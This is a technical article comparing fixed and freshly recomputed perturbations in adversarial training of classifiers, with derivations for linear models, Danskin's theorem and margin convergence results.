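# Fixed and freshly computed perturbations in adversarial training: effects on the learned weights and on the theory

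## What adversarial training computes, and what it means to fix the perturbation

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that maps an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a picture, to one of several labels, and its output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, and moving the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

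$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x, y).$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice each update averages the gradient over a small batch of inputs, and one pass through all the data is an epoch.

Networks trained this way can be accurate and still very fragile. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction calculated to raise the loss, and accuracy fell to 6.4%.

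The perturbation $\delta$ is the change added to the input. It needs a size limit, because an attacker who could replace the whole picture would always succeed. The size of $\delta$, measured by some norm, can therefore be at most a budget $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed perturbations fill a box. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so they fill a ball. We write $\mathcal S$ for the allowed set in either case.

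### The objective and the two standard attacks

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each input at the current weights. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. The robust loss is $\rho(\theta)$, and a value near zero would mean that no perturbation within the budget causes a large loss.

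For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on approximate attacks. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here the gradient is with respect to the input, not the weights. If the loss were a straight-line function of the input, its rise would be $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$, and inside an $\ell_\infty$ box that product is largest when every coordinate of $\delta$ takes the full $\pm\varepsilon$ with the sign of the matching gradient coordinate. FGSM is the exact answer to this linearised problem. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

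$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM perturbations. It classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly, but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. When they trained the same network on PGD perturbations instead, it classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. But PGD training with $K$ steps needs roughly $K+1$ times as much computation per weight update as ordinary training.

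Both recipes recompute the perturbation as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues said of theirs that "we continually update our supply of adversarial examples". They gave the clean and the perturbed loss equal weight, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) similarly used 16 perturbed images in each batch of 32. The loss on clean examples does not depend on $\delta$, so it does not affect the contrast between fixed and fresh perturbations.

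### Sharing across inputs and fixing across iterations

A universal perturbation is one that all inputs share, whether or not it changes during training. Universal and input-specific perturbations both exist in fixed and changing forms.

The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues computes a new perturbation for each input at each update. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which concerns networks that predict electricity demand, instead generates one altered version of each input before the first iteration and keeps it throughout training. These alterations come from simple attack templates, such as scaling a reading up, and are made without gradients, so a fixed perturbation need not be the worst one for any model. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes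 earlier defences that precompute a set of universal perturbations, which are shared across inputs, and then train against that set. The method it presents divides each batch into small groups and computes a new perturbation for each group at every update.

| | Fixed during training | Fresh at every update |
|---|---|---|
| Each input has its own | Demand readings altered once, before training | PGD training, Mądry and colleagues |
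| Inputs share one | Precomputed universal perturbations | Group perturbations, Mummadi and colleagues |

Sharing has its own effect on the objective. It moves the maximum outside the average, so that one $\delta$ has to serve for the whole data distribution:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,\mathbb E\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

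Mummadi and colleagues prove the inequality in one line by noting that an attacker who may choose a perturbation separately for each input can always choose the same $\delta$ for all of them. The inequality holds at any given $\theta$ and does not involve time.

The refresh interval is the number of weight updates made before the perturbation is recomputed. It is one for fresh perturbations and the whole training run for fixed ones, and it can take any value in between. The interval doesn't fully describe a method, because some methods adjust the previous perturbation each time instead of restarting the search from the clean input.

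The best-known case is the "free" training of Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The method computes the gradients for the weights and the input in one backward pass, and uses them to update $\theta$ and $\delta$ respectively. It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch. As *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out, it does not reset $\delta$ between batches, so the new images begin with a perturbation made for other images. That could help only if perturbations work to some extent across images, and *SORA* (2026) links the method to the existence of universal perturbations. $\delta$ can still change quickly, because each step has the full size $\varepsilon$, so a coordinate at $+\varepsilon$ can reach $-\varepsilon$ in two updates. On CIFAR-10, free training with $m=8$ reached 46.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for 7-step PGD training,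 and took about a seventh of the time. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, had earlier carried over a single perturbation shared by all inputs.

Other methods carry a separate perturbation for each image from one epoch to the next. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this and restarts from a small random perturbation every few epochs. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) follows a similar schedule, returning to the original images after a set number of epochs.

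### The two weight updates

Take $n$ training inputs, each with its own perturbation. The two procedures differ in one symbol:

$$\text{fixed:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

$$\text{fresh:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\, x_i+\delta_i^*(\theta_t),\, y_i)$$

where $\delta_i^*(\theta_t)$ maximises the loss on input $i$ at the current weights.

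A toy model with a single weight makes the consequences easy to follow. Let the loss on an input $x$ be $(\theta - x)^2$, let the only training input be $x=0$, and let $\delta$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. The worst perturbation is the end of the interval farther from $\theta$, so the robust loss is $(|\theta|+1)^2$. Its minimum is 1, at $\theta=0$. Start at $\theta_0=-0.5$ with $\eta=0.1$. The worst perturbation there is $\delta=1$, and both procedures move the weight to $-0.2$. At $-0.2$ the worst perturbation is still $1$, and both move to $0.04$. Now they part. The fixed procedure keeps $\delta=1$, goes on to $0.232$ and eventually converges to $\theta=1$. The fresh procedure switches to $\delta=-1$, steps back to $-0.168$ and from then on hops from one side of zero to the other, approaching $\pm0.11$. (A learning rate that shrinks over time would bring it to rest at zero.)

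Training with fixed perturbations and training with freshly computed ones always take the same first step if the fixed perturbations are the maximisers at the initial weights and both procedures use the same ones. If the fixed perturbations come from another network or a template, the two procedures may differ from the start. How soon they diverge after a shared first step depends on how quickly the worst perturbation changes. Zheng and colleagues measured something close to this in trained networks. They tested adversarial examples made for the models of the three preceding epochs on the current model, and the examples kept more than 93% of their strength, whether measured by error rate or by loss. Early in training, though, the weights change drastically, and perturbations from those epochs tend to be useless later, so the method resets them. A perturbation fixed at initialisation is computed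 before any of these early changes.

### Danskin's theorem

The fresh update seems incomplete. Since $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, the chain rule should give both the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ at the perturbed input and a term for how $\delta^*$ changes with $\theta$, but the update uses only the first.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this. Mądry and colleagues state it for a loss that is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, and for a compact set $\mathcal S$ (closed and bounded, as a box or a ball is). Let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the worst-case loss on one input. Its slope in a direction $h$ is

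$$\phi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $\mathcal S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

So the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with the maximising perturbation held constant. Intuitively, at a maximum no small allowed shift of $\delta$ raises the loss to first order, so the term that comes from $\delta$'s dependence on the weights is zero. With FGSM, that term vanishes because the sign function is flat almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a limitation, because training then cannot account for how the attack will respond to a change in the weights. They also tried attacks that vary smoothly with the weights, but these regularised the model much less.

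Without the uniqueness condition, a step against the gradient at a maximiser can raise the robust loss. In the toy model at $\theta=0$, the perturbations $1$ and $-1$ tie. Their gradients are $-2$ and $2$, and a step against either one moves the weight away from the minimum and raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at *any* maximiser reduces the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is nonzero. Their proof shows that the loss rises along the gradient, but the loss need not fall in the opposite direction, because another of the tied maximisers can give a higher loss there. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample and shows that the failure does not depend on the learning rate. For losses convex in the weights, the version of the theorem in *Algorithms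 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) handles ties correctly, because it takes the generalised gradients of $\phi$ to be all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied maximisers. In the toy model these averages fill the interval from $-2$ to $2$, which contains zero, as it should at a minimum.

How much this matters for real networks is hard to judge. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found many separate maxima, nearly at right angles to one another, with very similar losses. Although these losses are not exactly equal, their closeness suggests that a small change in the weights could switch the worst perturbation to a quite different one.

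The theorem's other conditions don't hold exactly either. Common network components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have no derivative at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argued that training would practically never land on one. PGD also only approximates the maximum, so, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, the theorem does not strictly apply. A poor enough approximation can stall training, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which this happens because the gradient at the wrong point is zero. Still, Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in their own runs. Latorre and colleagues, whose corrected method did better early in training, concede that plain PGD still does better on networks combining ReLU with batch normalisation (a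 standard rescaling of internal signals), and that current theory cannot explain why. The theorem is a good reason to expect the fresh update to work, but it does not fully explain the results.

### Ordinary training on an altered dataset

The fixed update needs no such theorem. Put $x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$, and it becomes plain gradient descent on

$$F_\delta(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i',y_i),$$

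the usual training loss for a dataset that happens to contain altered inputs. Whatever mathematicians can prove about ordinary training on arbitrary data carries over at once. That is the attraction of freezing for theory.

The cost is that $F_\delta$ is not the robust loss, and the error always has the same sign. Let $\rho$ now denote the robust loss averaged over the $n$ training inputs. At any weights, $F_\delta(\theta)\le\rho(\theta)$, because $\rho$ uses the worst perturbation of each input and $F_\delta$ merely some allowed one. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the robust loss. Then

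$$\min_\theta F_\delta(\theta)\;\le\;F_\delta(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\rho(\hat\theta)=\min_\theta\rho(\theta).$$

This holds for every choice of fixed perturbations, including the cleverest, which gives the max-min inequality:

$$\max_\delta\min_\theta F_\delta(\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_\delta F_\delta(\theta).$$

On the left, the attacker chooses the perturbations before the weights are fitted, and on the right, afterwards. The minimum loss under fixed perturbations is therefore at most the minimum robust loss.

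The gap can be large. In the toy model, training on any fixed $\delta$ moves the weight to $\theta=\delta$ and brings the loss to zero, while the lowest possible robust loss is 1. With $\delta=1$, the trained weight has a robust loss of 4. Training on the clean input would leave the weight at $0$, where the robust loss is 1. Reaching zero loss on the altered data can therefore leave a model less robust than no defence at all. For some losses the two sides of the inequality are equal, but equal minimum values don't guarantee that the two procedures find the same weights.

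### Three ways to make the dynamics tractable

Calculating how training moves the weights is difficult because the perturbation $\delta^*(\theta_t)$ changes at every step and usually has no closed-form expression. Of the three ways to handle this, one is to fix the perturbation. The other two keep it dependent on the weights, and many analyses use one of them.

One can bound the effect of the perturbation, or of the error in computing it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how far an attack $x^k$ is from solving the inner problem by

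$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1-\langle x^k-x,\nabla_x L\rangle,$$

with the gradient taken at $x^k$. This is the most that the loss could still rise, to first order, by moving to any other point within the budget. By keeping $c$ small they obtain a convergence guarantee for training as a whole, even though Danskin's exact assumptions fail for their networks. A value of zero does not certify the worst perturbation overall, since a merely local maximum also gives zero.

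Or one can substitute a formula for the perturbation. Sometimes the formula is approximate. Gu, Guo and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent*, replace $K$ small attack steps by their first-order expansion, which is $K\eta$ times the input gradient when the attack uses the same step size as the weights. For batches of a single input, their expected weight update is then, up to higher-order terms, a step of ordinary gradient descent on

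$$\mathbb E[L]+\frac{K\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2\big].$$

The fresh perturbation has turned into a penalty on sensitivity to the input. This requires a smooth loss and small steps.

Exact formulas for the inner maximum exist mainly where the model depends on its input through a single weighted sum. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies such models under an $\ell_2$ budget. A perturbation can shift the sum by at most the budget times the length of the weight vector, so a search over thousands of coordinates reduces to a one-dimensional problem, which Sabelli solves at every update. The analysis covers training until Danskin's theorem first fails, as it does when all the weights are zero. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) also uses an explicit inner maximum, for logistic regression under an $\ell_\infty$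 budget, to write out gradient descent step by step.

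## Linear models solved by hand with fixed and with fresh perturbations

Linear models are simple enough that we can solve for the trained weights under both procedures and compare them. In linear regression, the model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $w\cdot x+b$, with weight vector $w$ and bias $b$. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the averages of the products $x_ix_j$), and the labels are $y=\beta\cdot x$ for some true weights $\beta$. The loss is the squared error. Without a defence, training recovers $w=\beta$ and $b=0$.

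### Fixed perturbations add a quadratic penalty

The simplest fixed perturbation is a single shift $\delta$ shared by all inputs. The prediction becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)+b = w\cdot x+(b+w\cdot\delta).$$

For any $w$, the bias $b$ can be chosen to cancel $w\cdot\delta$, so the best weights are the same on the shifted data as on the original data, and only the bias changes. This holds for any loss that depends on the input only through the prediction. But with $b=-\beta\cdot\delta$, the model is exact on the shifted inputs and wrong by $\beta\cdot\delta$ on every clean one. A model without a bias cannot cancel the shift, which then adds a penalty of $(w\cdot\delta)^2$ to the loss.

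Now let each input keep its own perturbation, drawn once from a set with mean zero and covariance $C$, independently of the input and its label. Write $r=y-w\cdot x$ for the residual, the error on the clean input. The perturbation changes it to $r-w\cdot\delta$. When we square this and average, the cross term $-2\,\mathbb E[r\,(w\cdot\delta)]$ is zero, because $\delta$ is independent of $r$ and has mean zero. That leaves

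$$F(w)=\mathbb E\big[(y-w\cdot x)^2\big]+w^\top C\,w.$$

On a finite dataset, the cross term is only approximately zero unless every input appears once with each perturbation in the set. If the perturbations in the set have a nonzero mean, a free bias absorbs it, and the penalty from $C$ remains.

The penalty $w^\top Cw$ is the variance that the perturbations add to the prediction. It penalises weights only in the directions that the set covers. If $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, this is ridge regression, the standard method that penalises the squared length of the weights. The budget limits how strong the penalty can be. The trace of $C$ is the average of $\|\delta\|^2$, so it is at most $\varepsilon^2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget. A set spread evenly over $d$ dimensions therefore adds at most $\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2/d$, which is very small when there are thousands of input features.

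The gradient of $F$ is $2[(\Sigma+C)w-\Sigma\beta]$. Setting it to zero gives the trained weights, provided $\Sigma+C$ is invertible:

$$w_\infty=(\Sigma+C)^{-1}\Sigma\beta.$$

The whole path is available too. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, and here it obeys a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whose solution is

$$w(t)=w_\infty+e^{-2(\Sigma+C)t}\,\big(w(0)-w_\infty\big).$$

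The distance to $w_\infty$ shrinks exponentially along each eigenvector of $\Sigma+C$, at a rate set by the eigenvalue. The perturbations therefore change the final weights and how fast training converges to them, but the problem is no harder to solve than ordinary least squares.

### Fresh perturbations make the equation nonlinear

A fresh perturbation has to make $|r-w\cdot\delta|$ as large as possible at the current weights. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, $|w\cdot\delta|$ can't exceed $\varepsilon\|w\|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. The sign should make the existing error bigger, so

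$$\delta^*=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad \rho(w)=\mathbb E\big[(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|)^2\big].$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$\rho(w)=\mathbb E[r^2]+2\varepsilon\|w\|\,\mathbb E|r|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2.$$

A fixed pair $\pm\varepsilon w/\|w\|$ with random signs would also add the last term, but only fresh perturbations stay aligned with $w$ as it turns. The middle term is the cross term that averaged to zero before. It no longer does because the sign of each fresh perturbation matches the residual of its own input.

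With Gaussian inputs these averages have simple formulas. Let $s=\sqrt{\mathbb E[r^2]}$ be the typical size of the residual. Then $\mathbb E|r|=\kappa s$ with $\kappa=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$. Differentiating $\rho$ gives the gradient flow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-2(1+\kappa\varepsilon q)\big[(\Sigma+\lambda I)w-\Sigma\beta\big],\qquad q=\frac{\|w\|}{s},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\kappa\varepsilon/q}{1+\kappa\varepsilon q}.$$

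The bracket is the same as for fixed perturbations, with $\lambda I$ in place of $C$, but $\lambda$ changes during training. When the weights are small and the errors are large, $q$ is small and the penalty is heavy. The penalty gets lighter as the fit improves. With $\Sigma=I$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $\lambda$ is about 7.5 at $w=0.1\beta$ and about 0.13 at $w=0.9\beta$. Because the coefficients depend on $w$, the equation is nonlinear, so the matrix exponential doesn't solve it.

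### A worked example with two features

Take $\Sigma=I$, $\beta=(1,0.5)$, no bias and a budget of $\varepsilon=1$. Since the labels have no noise, $s=\|w-\beta\|$ and the robust loss is

$$\rho(w)=\|w-\beta\|^2+2\kappa\,\|w-\beta\|\,\|w\|+\|w\|^2.$$

The undefended weights $w=\beta$ have a robust loss of $\|\beta\|^2=1.25$. A model that always predicts zero scores 1.25 as well.

Now suppose training uses the fixed pair $\pm(0,1)$, each with probability one half. These perturbations change only the second feature, so the only nonzero entry of $C$ is a 1 in the second diagonal position, and $w_\infty=(1,0.25)$. The loss on the altered data is only 0.125, but the robust loss is about 1.54, which is higher than with no defence.

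Halving the second weight lowers $\|w\|^2$ by about 0.19, but it also creates errors where there were none. These errors add 0.06 to the loss directly and another 0.41 through the middle term, because a worst-case perturbation increases every existing error. The larger weight, on the first feature, does not change.

For fresh perturbations we need the minimum of $\rho$. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing along $\beta$ has the smallest residuals, so the minimum has the form $w=c\beta$. For $c$ between 0 and 1,

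$$\rho(c\beta)=1.25\,\big[1-2(1-\kappa)\,c(1-c)\big].$$

This is smallest at $c=\tfrac12$, where $w=(0.5,0.25)$ and the robust loss is about 1.12.

A fixed set can reach the same weights. The pair $\pm\beta/\|\beta\|$ has covariance $C=\beta\beta^\top/\|\beta\|^2$, and $(I+C)^{-1}\beta=\beta/2$. So the problem with $\pm(0,1)$ was its direction. But choosing the right pair in advance requires knowing the direction of $\beta$, which training is supposed to find. The match is also exact only when $\varepsilon=1$.

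Running the actual attack once, at the initial weights, and keeping the resulting perturbations does much worse here. If training starts from tiny weights pointing along $(0,1)$, every initial residual is almost equal to its label, so each input keeps the perturbation $-\mathrm{sign}(y)\,(0,1)$. These perturbations depend on the labels, so the cross term doesn't vanish and the formula with $C$ no longer applies. Solving the least-squares problem on the altered inputs gives $w\approx(1.30,0.41)$. The second feature now has the sign of the label subtracted from it, which pulls predictions toward zero, and the fit compensates by raising the first weight above its true value. The training loss is 0.12 and the robust loss is 2.61.

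| Perturbations used in training | Final weights | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Fixed pair ±(0, 1) | (1, 0.25) | 1.54 |
| Attack frozen at small weights along (0, 1) | (1.30, 0.41) | 2.61 |
| Fixed pair along β | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.12 |
| Fresh | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.12 |

The size of the budget matters in a way that no fixed set reproduces. For general $\varepsilon$ the robust minimum is still $w=c\beta$, with

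$$c=\frac{1-\kappa\varepsilon}{1-2\kappa\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{for }\ \kappa<\varepsilon<1/\kappa.$$

The robust loss is minimized at $w=\beta$ when $\varepsilon$ is below $\kappa\approx0.80$, and at $w=0$ when $\varepsilon$ is above $1/\kappa\approx1.25$. At $w=\beta$ there are no residuals, and shrinking the weights creates some. These residuals raise the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the reduction in $\|w\|^2$ lowers it in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so for small $\varepsilon$ shrinking the weights increases the loss. A fixed set of perturbations with $C\beta\neq0$ moves the weights away from $\beta$ however small $\varepsilon$ is. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the fixed pair along $\beta$ shrinks the weights to $0.8\beta$ and raises the robust loss from its minimum of 0.31 to 0.41.

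### Exact dynamics in high dimensions

The formulas so far describe gradient flow on the average loss. In July 2026 Sabelli worked out what happens in stochastic gradient descent, where each update uses one random example and a fresh perturbation. The theory assumes a model built on a single weighted sum and Gaussian inputs from one or two classes. If there are two classes, their covariance matrices must commute. Each example is used once, the learning rate is $\eta/d$, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension $d$.

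Under these assumptions, randomness averages out as $d$ grows. The robust loss, the length of the weight vector and its distance from the robust optimum follow the solution of a deterministic system of differential equations, with an error that shrinks like $d^{-a}$ for any $a<\tfrac12$.

For squared loss and a single Gaussian class, the system is short enough to write down. Let $\sigma_j$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, and let $w_j$ and $\beta_j$ be the components of $w$ and $\beta$ along the matching eigenvectors. Measure time as the number of updates divided by $d$, and write $m_j$ and $p_j$ for the limiting values of $w_j\beta_j$ and $w_j^2$. Then

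$$\dot m_j=-\eta(1+\kappa\varepsilon q)\big[(\sigma_j+\lambda)m_j-\sigma_j\beta_j^2\big],$$

$$\dot p_j=-2\eta(1+\kappa\varepsilon q)\big[(\sigma_j+\lambda)p_j-\sigma_jm_j\big]+\frac{\eta^2}{d}\,\sigma_j\,\rho,$$

with $q$ and $\lambda$ as before. The system is closed, because $q$ and $\rho$ depend only on $\|w\|^2=\sum_jp_j$ and, for noise-free labels, $s^2=\sum_j\sigma_j(p_j-2m_j+\beta_j^2)$. The last term of the second equation is the noise from using one example at a time. Nothing in the derivation freezes the perturbation. Its whole effect on the dynamics passes through the single number $q$, and a computer can solve the equations step by step.

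Sabelli shows that, because of the noise term, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the robust optimum. The robust loss stays positive even at its minimum, so the noise term persists there, and any fixed step is too large once the weights are close enough. In ordinary noise-free least squares, every residual is zero at $\beta$, so the noise term vanishes there and any constant learning rate below a known threshold brings the weights steadily closer.

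If $q$ converges during training, so does $\lambda$, and in high dimensions the weights converge to $(\Sigma+\lambda_\infty I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta$. This is the fixed-perturbation solution for a set with covariance $\lambda_\infty I$, so a suitable ridge penalty could replace the attack if $\lambda_\infty$ were known beforehand. Sabelli assumes that $q$ converges and supports this with simulations over a range of budgets and learning rates, but there is no proof yet.

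In the limit of small learning rates, the thresholds 0.80 and 1.25 of the worked example generalise to

$$\varepsilon_-=\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j\beta_j^2}{\sum_j\beta_j^2/\sigma_j}},\qquad \varepsilon_+=\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2\beta_j^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j\beta_j^2}},$$

where the sums run over directions with $\sigma_j>0$. If $\beta$ relies on directions in which the inputs barely vary, the denominator of $\varepsilon_-$ is large and even a small budget changes the solution. With a learning rate that does not shrink to zero, the limits of both the prediction error and the weights' length stay positive at any finite $d$, so the weights never settle exactly at $\beta$ or at zero.

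Sabelli also compares the adversarial run with stochastic ridge regression whose learning rate and penalty follow the same schedules. The two paths differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2(\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi)$ over a bounded time, as long as the error and the length of the weights stay within fixed bounds. So for small budgets, training on fresh perturbations is close to ridge regression with a penalty that changes over time.

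The equations can also help in choosing a learning rate. Sabelli studies two idealised rules, which both need information unavailable in practice. One takes the step that lowers the robust loss most, and the other takes the one that brings the weights closest to the robust optimum. The first rule's steps can be much too small when the input variances are very unequal, though a large $\lambda$ reduces the difference.

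### Other norms and classification

The same calculation works for any norm. If $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, the largest possible value of $w\cdot\delta$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The robust squared loss is therefore $(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

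Classification with labels $y=\pm1$ is similar. Standard losses have the form $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$ with $g$ increasing, or at least never decreasing, and the robust loss is $g(\varepsilon\|w\|_*-y\,w\cdot x)$. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use this to study a single gradient step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The worst perturbation is $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and each weight moves in proportion to

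$$g'(\cdot)\,\big(y\,x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big).$$

The strength of feature $i$ is $a_i=\mathbb E[y\,x_i]$, after centring the feature between the two classes. If the feature is independent of the others given the label and has a nonzero weight, a training step shrinks that weight on average whenever $|a_i|<\varepsilon$. The weights of weak features therefore go to zero, and the solution tends to be sparse.

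With a frozen perturbation, $\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ in this formula becomes the sign of the *initial* weight. A feature with strength $a_i$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$ and a positive initial weight then has strength $a_i-\varepsilon$ in the altered data, which is negative. Training therefore drives the weight through zero to negative values, which are useful on the altered data but have the wrong sign for clean data. A fresh perturbation reverses as soon as the weight crosses zero and so keeps it near zero, though with finite steps the weight may switch sign repeatedly.

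Chalasani and colleagues tested the sparsity on real data, using the Gini index to measure how unevenly the features contribute to each prediction. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features dominate. For logistic regression on Spambase, a collection of emails, adversarial training raised the index by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%. An explicit $\ell_1$ penalty raised it by 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. The two increases are similar, roughly as expected if an $\ell_\infty$ attack on a linear model works like an $\ell_1$ penalty. The increases differed more for a deep network on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the index by 0.081 and the penalty raised it by only 0.022, with a larger loss of accuracy.

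### Which margin training maximises

A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. The usual losses then have no minimum at any finite $w$, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers the loss further. The weights grow forever, and only their direction matters. For ordinary gradient descent, earlier work had shown that the direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The margin is

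$$\gamma=\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i.$$

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the corresponding result for fresh perturbations and the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. If the $\ell_2$ budget is smaller than $\gamma$, the direction of $w$ converges to the same maximum-margin classifier as it does without perturbations. Intuitively, the classifier farthest from all the examples is already the hardest to fool by moving them.

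Adversarial training converges in direction faster than ordinary training. After $T$ steps the error in direction, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle, is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. The perturbation lowers the effective margin from $\gamma$ to $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so the training loss falls more slowly and the gradients stay large for longer. The weights therefore grow faster in the right direction, while their component in other directions stays bounded. The loss on *clean* examples also falls much faster, roughly like $e^{-\sqrt T}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/T$ for ordinary training.

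However, the fast rate requires $\gamma-\varepsilon$ to be about $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ (times a factor that depends on the data), so one has to know the margin and the length of the run in advance and set the budget just below the margin. The abstract of the conference version, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2020), accordingly states the result for a fixed $T$. With a budget chosen once for all $T$, the same argument gives only a logarithmic rate with a better constant. The proof also assumes that the inputs have length at most 1 and that the examples nearest the boundary span the whole space.

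For other norms the limit itself changes. Under an $\ell_q$ budget smaller than the $\ell_q$ margin, the direction converges to the maximiser of

$$\min_i\ \big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)\quad\text{over}\quad\|w\|_2=1.$$

This is the largest $\ell_2$ margin that remains after the worst $\ell_q$ perturbation. As the budget approaches the $\ell_q$ margin, the solution approaches the classifier with the largest $\ell_q$ margin. The guaranteed rate here is only $1/\log T$. If the budget exceeds the $\ell_q$ margin, the robust loss has a finite minimum and the weights stop growing.

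Li and colleagues tested the speed-up on four points in the plane, with a budget of 95% of the margin and 25,000 steps, and found the predicted gap in both clean loss and direction. They also trained small networks to tell the digits 2 and 9 apart. Adversarial training again fitted the clean training images faster, but the advantage shrank as the networks got wider. They attribute this to wider networks having larger margins and so needing a larger budget.

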